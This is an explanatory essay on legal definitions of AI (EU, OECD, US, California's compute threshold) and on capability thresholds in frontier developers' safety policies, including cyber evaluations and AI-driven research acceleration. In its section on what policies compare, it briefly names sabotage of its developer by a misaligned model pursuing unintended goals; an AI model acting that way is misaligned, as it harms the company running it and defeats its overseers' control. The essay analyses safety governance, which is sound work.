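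The Commission generally defends its approach by arguing that AI systems vary too much for an exhaustive list, so nobody should apply the definition mechanically. A recital also required it to draw some line between AI and "simpler traditional software". It adds that heuristics may lack the adaptability and generalisation of systems that learn from experience. This fits poorly with paragraph 23, where the Commission explains that a system need not adapt after release to count as AI.

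In its commentary *EU*, the law firm Linklaters accepts that no definition could draw a bright line, but argues that the Commission could have presumed for now that only certain technologies, such as machine learning, are AI. That would have been much clearer, but it would also have left out the logic-based systems that the recital names.

Linklaters doubts that the confusion matters much in practice, because the Act's main duties apply to a few narrow categories, and technology sophisticated enough for those uses will often clearly be AI. The Commission likewise expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act. The confusion therefore matters little for chess engines, but it matters more for credit scoring, which is a high-risk use that a very simple formula can perform.

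The Commission does not appear to have revised its definition guidelines in 2026, although *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025) described them as "designed to evolve over time". Its *AI Act* page, which covers changes made in 2026, still directs companies to them. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission published separate draft guidelines in May 2026 on which AI systems are high-risk. An amendment to the Act has also delayed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

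### The OECD and the United States

The EU took most of the wording of its AI definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mainly rich countries. The OECD's definition also depends on whether a system "infers" how to generate outputs, but it doesn't exclude rules that people wrote. The OECD's explanatory memorandum describes AI systems as combining models "developed manually or automatically", and it includes symbolic systems whose representations may come from people. An expert system therefore clearly counts as AI under the OECD's definition.

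American federal agencies use a definition of AI from section 238(g) of a 2018 defence law. A system counts as AI if it meets any one of the definition's criteria. One covers systems that learn from experience, and another covers systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception, cognition or planning. The second could easily include a chess program or a classical planner.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) interprets that list much more narrowly. Its April 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". OMB also tells agencies that no system is too simple to qualify, however few parameters it has. OMB's interpretation is close to the method rule, and its treatment of simple learned models is almost the opposite of that in the Commission's paragraph 49.

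The table applies the three approaches to the same systems. The entries are interpretations of the texts, not official rulings.

| System | EU guidelines | OECD definition | OMB memorandum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax chess program with hand-written evaluation | not AI | probably AI | probably not AI |
| Medical expert system with hand-written rules | probably AI | AI | probably not AI |
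| Route planner using A* alone | unclear | probably AI | probably not AI |
| Credit-scoring regression fitted to past loans | probably AI | AI | AI |

American federal rules treat map software in two different ways. A 2022 law excludes common commercial products with AI inside them, such as a "map navigation system", from its definition of an AI system. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) includes planning a journey with an "AI-driven" map application among the common uses of AI that agencies have to report collectively. The two rules are compatible because agencies report uses of AI and not "AI systems", but an official could easily miss the difference.

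M-25-21 is the guidance in force. It replaced M-24-10, a Biden administration memorandum (AGORA, *Memo 25-21*, 2025). Agencies were still applying M-25-21 in August 2026, when the government's personnel office advised them on how it affects hiring.

### Counting computation

California avoided much of this argument by defining the models it regulates partly by how much computation went into training them. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious safety incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is a broadly trained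 model that people can adapt to many tasks. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A common approximation is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the limit. Training the same model on twice as much text would exceed the limit.

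A developer can calculate training compute before training starts, without deciding what "infers" means. Classical software falls outside a training-compute threshold because it has no training run. Even the very long computation that settled the Pythagorean triples problem would not count towards the threshold, because it was all search.

The limit works less well as a measure of what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and said public estimates of the models' training computation had typically been too high. Outsiders relying on them would therefore have misjudged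 which models the law covers.

If better methods cut the training computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.2 × 10²⁵ two years later. A fixed limit between those figures would cover the first model to have the ability but miss a later, equally capable one. A limit on training computation also leaves out the effect of the scaffold. A different scaffold greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 without any further training.

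SB 53 still has some use despite Kaplan's statement. Anyone who has trained one model above the limit is a frontier developer, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that at least one Claude model exceeded it. Some of the law's duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to the whole company. But the transparency report is required when a developer releases a new frontier model, so a developer could release a powerful model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations without publishing a report. Kaplan also called computation "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports using it to identify the companies worth watching, though not every model worth examining.

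Legislators can lower the compute limit or add other tests. SB 53 requires California's technology department to review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's limit. The Commission can also designate a model below that limit because of its capabilities. Several AI companies rely on capability thresholds in their own safety policies and test models directly for dangerous abilities.

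### Regulating the decision

If a manager at the bank in the earlier example chose the numbers 3 and 0.8 from experience instead of fitting them to old loans, every applicant would get the same score as before. Under OMB's approach, the fitted formula is AI and the manager's is not, and the EU's recital suggests the same distinction. That distinction is hard to justify to someone who has been refused a loan.

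One solution is to regulate the decision, whether or not the software that makes it uses machine learning. The EU already does this in Article 22 of its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises or that the person has explicitly consented to. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention and contest the result.

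In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 of the GDPR to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated scores and sold them to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to grant a loan. The Court did not need to decide whether SCHUFA's statistical methods counted as AI.

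There are good reasons to keep some rules specific to AI. The European Commission argues on its AI Act page that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. That is a problem with a large neural network, but anyone can read a simple credit-scoring formula and see that each missed payment counts against the applicant. Requirements to check training data also make no sense for a program that has none. And Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions about individuals, so it offers no protection against a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

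A law about decisions also has to specify how much human involvement exempts a decision, which can be as hard as defining AI. OMB's strictest requirements apply only when AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), the personnel office thinks AI output is generally not a principal basis when an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The office concluded that software for evaluating job applicants would usually not have to meet the requirements, which include testing before use and monitoring for harm.

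Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool can strongly influence who gets hired without formally making the decision. The personnel office's test would be reasonable if officials reviewed each case independently. An agency could check this by counting how often their decisions differ from the software's recommendations. If they almost never differ, the software may be making the decisions in practice.

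## Should a danger threshold count what existing tools can already do?

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a company's policy requires new safeguards, such as tighter security or limits on who may use a model. Whoever sets the threshold can measure either what people can do with the model in total or only how much more they can do with it than with existing tools.

Suppose testers hide 100 flaws in each of two pieces of software. One hypothetical regulator requires safeguards for any model that finds at least 60 of the 100. Another requires them for any model that lets people find at least 20 more than existing tools do.

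| Software | Existing tools find | Model finds | Both together find | Total rule (60) | Added rule (20 more) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web browser | 70 | 75 | 78 | crossed | not crossed (8 more) |
| Factory controller | 5 | 35 | 36 | not crossed | crossed (31 more) |

The total rule restricts the browser model, which would hardly help an attacker who already has good tools, but allows the controller model, which lets an attacker find about seven times as much.

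Subtracting the existing tools' score from the model's can understate what the model adds. The browser model scores only five points above the existing tools, but if its 75 flaws had included the 30 that those tools missed, the two together would have found all 100. Similarly, Wu's method scored far below AlphaGeometry but solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had missed. A fair test would compare the results of a group given both the tools and the model with those of a group given only the tools.

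The added rule suits dangers that come from people, because an attacker who is refused the model will use the next best tool. It makes much less sense when the danger comes from the model itself, because a model that might sabotage the company running it is no safer just because a rival's model might do the same.

### What the policies compare

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026 and still current in early December) sets one danger threshold relative to a baseline of available tools and another without a baseline. The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is whether a well-funded team could use the model to do what would "otherwise" require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". The threshold for sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning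 one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, has no baseline.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main capability levels. OpenAI summarizes High capabilities as those that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical ones as those that could "introduce unprecedented new pathways". Both descriptions imply a comparison with what people can already do, and the framework's criteria include whether a harm is "net new". But the Critical level for cyberattacks concerns what a "tool-augmented model" can do and doesn't specify a baseline year.

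The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. It covers models that significantly lower the barriers facing attackers or significantly increase the damage they can do. This also requires a comparison, but the code doesn't set a baseline date and lets companies define their own risk levels.

| Policy | Danger | Baseline |
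| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | novel chemical or biological weapons | the best AI models of 2023 |
| Anthropic | sabotage by a misaligned model | none |
| Anthropic | much faster AI research | the fastest sustained progress without much help from AI |
| OpenAI | known biological or chemical threats (High) | tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI | AI that improves AI (High) | OpenAI's researchers in 2024 |
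| EU code | large-scale cyberattacks | existing barriers to attackers, with no date |

The policies also differ on which scaffolds to use in testing. OpenAI aims to test a model with the best scaffolds available, while under the EU code, testers should match the tools that attackers could realistically use. Anthropic's current policy has no specific rule on this, though its 2024 version called for tests that match the effort expected from an adversary. The company explains that it can't yet describe in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

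Strong scaffolds are the right choice for a safety test, given how much a harness changed the ARC-AGI-3 scores. But if the threshold counts only what the model adds, the comparison group also needs the scaffold's ordinary software. If only the people with the model get an automatic testing program, the model will be credited with whatever that program finds.

In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its highest level, Critical. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, which is a weaker claim than finding that Astra had them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the 2025 framework did not yet specify what safeguards a Critical model would need.

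### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Software security is a hard test for a danger threshold that counts only what AI adds to existing tools, because those tools are good. Since around 1990, programmers have used fuzzers, which feed software many odd inputs and record which ones crash it. An attacker who finds a flaw must then exploit it, which means using it to make the software do something its owner did not intend.

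When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a leap in both skills and gave access only to selected organisations, which would use the model to secure their software. That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and reached a different conclusion about each skill.

Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they used scores for an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models were near the maximum on several of the older tests.

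Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, also found a step up over earlier models, in a field that was already improving quickly. A measure like "seven months ahead of trend" can hide that wider improvement, because it counts only what a model adds to a baseline that rises every month. A model exactly on the trend line would score zero, however dangerous the trend had become.

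The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it, or 3.62 times that level, in May. But Anthropic's programme came with up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were also searching much harder. If an older model found flaws at a constant rate per dollar, spending 3.62 times as much on it would have produced the same rise as in May. In practice the easy flaws would run out and the older model would need more money than that, but we can't tell how much more from these counts. Separating the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching requires giving both models the same code and the same budget, and Epoch AI found no public benchmark for finding flaws that was still hard enough to tell the best models apart.

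One project, the heavily audited code library curl, offers a rough comparison with earlier tools. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

This is good evidence that Mythos Preview added little for curl in the spring of 2026. It is weaker evidence about other software, because curl's earlier tools had presumably already removed most of the flaws that any tool could find. Those tools included learned models, so the result doesn't show how much Mythos Preview adds to a fuzzer, which would be closer to a comparison with a 2021 baseline.

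Epoch AI thinks that Mythos Preview may be comparable to an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good. It thinks the main improvements are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. These could save engineers a lot of time. Suppose two tools each find the same 20 real flaws, one in a list of 100 reports and the other in a list of 25, and an engineer needs an hour to check each report. The first tool takes five hours of work per real flaw, and the second takes an hour and a quarter. A threshold that only counts flaws would treat the tools as equal, so it needs to measure time or cost as well.

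### When the danger is speed

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is met if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Neither condition requires a model to pass a particular test.

For the second, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that a substantial part of the doubling comes from automating research rather than from hiring more people or buying more chips. People, language models and ordinary software can all contribute to the measured speed, but the baseline already includes the tools researchers used before AI began to help.

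Doubling the overall rate of progress requires more than doubling the rate of algorithmic progress if computation keeps growing at its usual rate. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain, so a year at double speed must bring the same gain. If computation still only triples that year, algorithms must become 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times as efficient, which normally takes three years.

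In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more labour this would take. In a simple economic model where labour and computing for experiments matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it without extra computing takes nine times as much effective labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra puts the requirement at four to nine times at first, rising to perhaps ten as the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits. However, in May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

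Anthropic changed its wording in April because of the gap between the two measures. Its earlier text could have meant doubling researchers' productivity, as Anthropic (2026) acknowledged, and that is a much lower threshold. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled that productivity by the second quarter of 2026, based on an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merged each day. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

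A revision in July settled another case. Suppose the company used to make six units of progress a year. The work has since become harder, so it would now make only three without AI, but with AI it still makes six. AI has doubled the rate of progress from what it would otherwise be, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of a runaway process in which AI improves AI, and here the trend might simply continue. That choice is defensible for that purpose, but it means a company could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without crossing the threshold.

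### Did Anthropic cross the line?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based partly on progress on an index that combines many benchmarks, which was 1.9 times as fast.

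In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that the acceleration figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. It may be lower with those models because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its own models, which would make the baseline too low and the acceleration look too large. The estimate could also be too low, because AI was already helping with some of the work before October 2025. If it had sped things up by then, progress without AI was slower than METR's baseline.

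METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes are additive and the rate has doubled, progress without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times its old rate. An 80% share easily meets Anthropic's requirement that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the change. But outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

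Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version allowed that the true figure might exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators, with a plausible range of 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody could have known whether the speed-up had reached 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

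On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that, according to a document dated the day before, the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

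The difference could affect what Anthropic has to do. Its policy requires an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold. On a strict reading, a company that crosses the threshold only on expected progress may not yet have such a model, so the requirement might not apply, though Anthropic could still arrange a review voluntarily. Counting expected progress is a sensible precaution, because a company that waits for several generations of data will learn about a doubling long after it began. The drawback is that outsiders will find an expectation even harder to check than a measurement.

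### The rising baseline

The main objection to counting only what a model adds to existing tools is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the tools of 2023 find 10 of 100 hidden flaws, each new model finds eight more than the last, and safeguards are required when a model adds at least 20. The next five models find 18, 26, 34, 42 and 50 flaws. None of them requires safeguards, because each adds only eight, even though the fifth finds five times as many flaws as the 2023 tools.

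Competition makes this worse. If a rival releases a model that finds 49 flaws just before the fifth model appears, the fifth adds only one. Each company can truthfully argue that its own release changes very little, even though the releases together change a lot.

Fixing the baseline at a date, as Anthropic and OpenAI do for some weapons risks, lets gains add up across models. Against the tools of 2023, the third model adds 24 flaws and crosses the threshold, as does every model after it. The safeguards stay in place, but the threshold no longer distinguishes a model that makes attacks much easier from one that merely matches a free download. A fixed baseline also gets harder to test against as time passes. Testers can take newer software away from the comparison group, but they can't make people forget what they have learned since 2023, and the old models may no longer be available.

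A second reply is to include ordinary software in the baseline but exclude frontier AI. The baseline should rise when fuzzers improve, because attackers then have a better alternative, but not when another company releases a language model. This way, one model's capabilities can't be used to excuse another's, and the baseline doesn't depend on a particular year. The line between ordinary software and AI will become less clear as models write more of the software, as Gemini did with heuristics for a classical planner. Even so, this baseline seems the best choice for deciding whether AI as a whole has created a danger.

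A company could also move the baseline only when it adds safeguards. In the example, the third model triggers new protections, and its score of 34 becomes the new baseline. The fourth and fifth models score 8 and 16 above that baseline. A sixth model, which finds 58, scores 24 above it and triggers the next round of protections. Small increases therefore add up until the company acts on them. This works only if the earlier safeguards were effective, because otherwise the new baseline leaves out a danger that still exists.

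Despite these replies, there is still a reason to know what a model adds today. Withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can download one that is at least as good, and Anthropic argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. Its policy therefore allows it to cite marginal risk, that is, to argue that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. The company's board and an independent trust must approve any decision to go ahead in which that argument plays a major role. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks even where its own contribution is small, though the company itself assesses both the total risk and its contribution.

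For misuse, a baseline without frontier AI can be used to decide whether safeguards are needed, and a current baseline can help estimate what a delay would achieve. By Epoch AI's figures, holding back Mythos Preview would have kept its ability to exploit flaws out of general use for about seven months, if other developers kept to the earlier trend. The delay might have achieved much less for its ability to find flaws, because earlier models could already do much of this.
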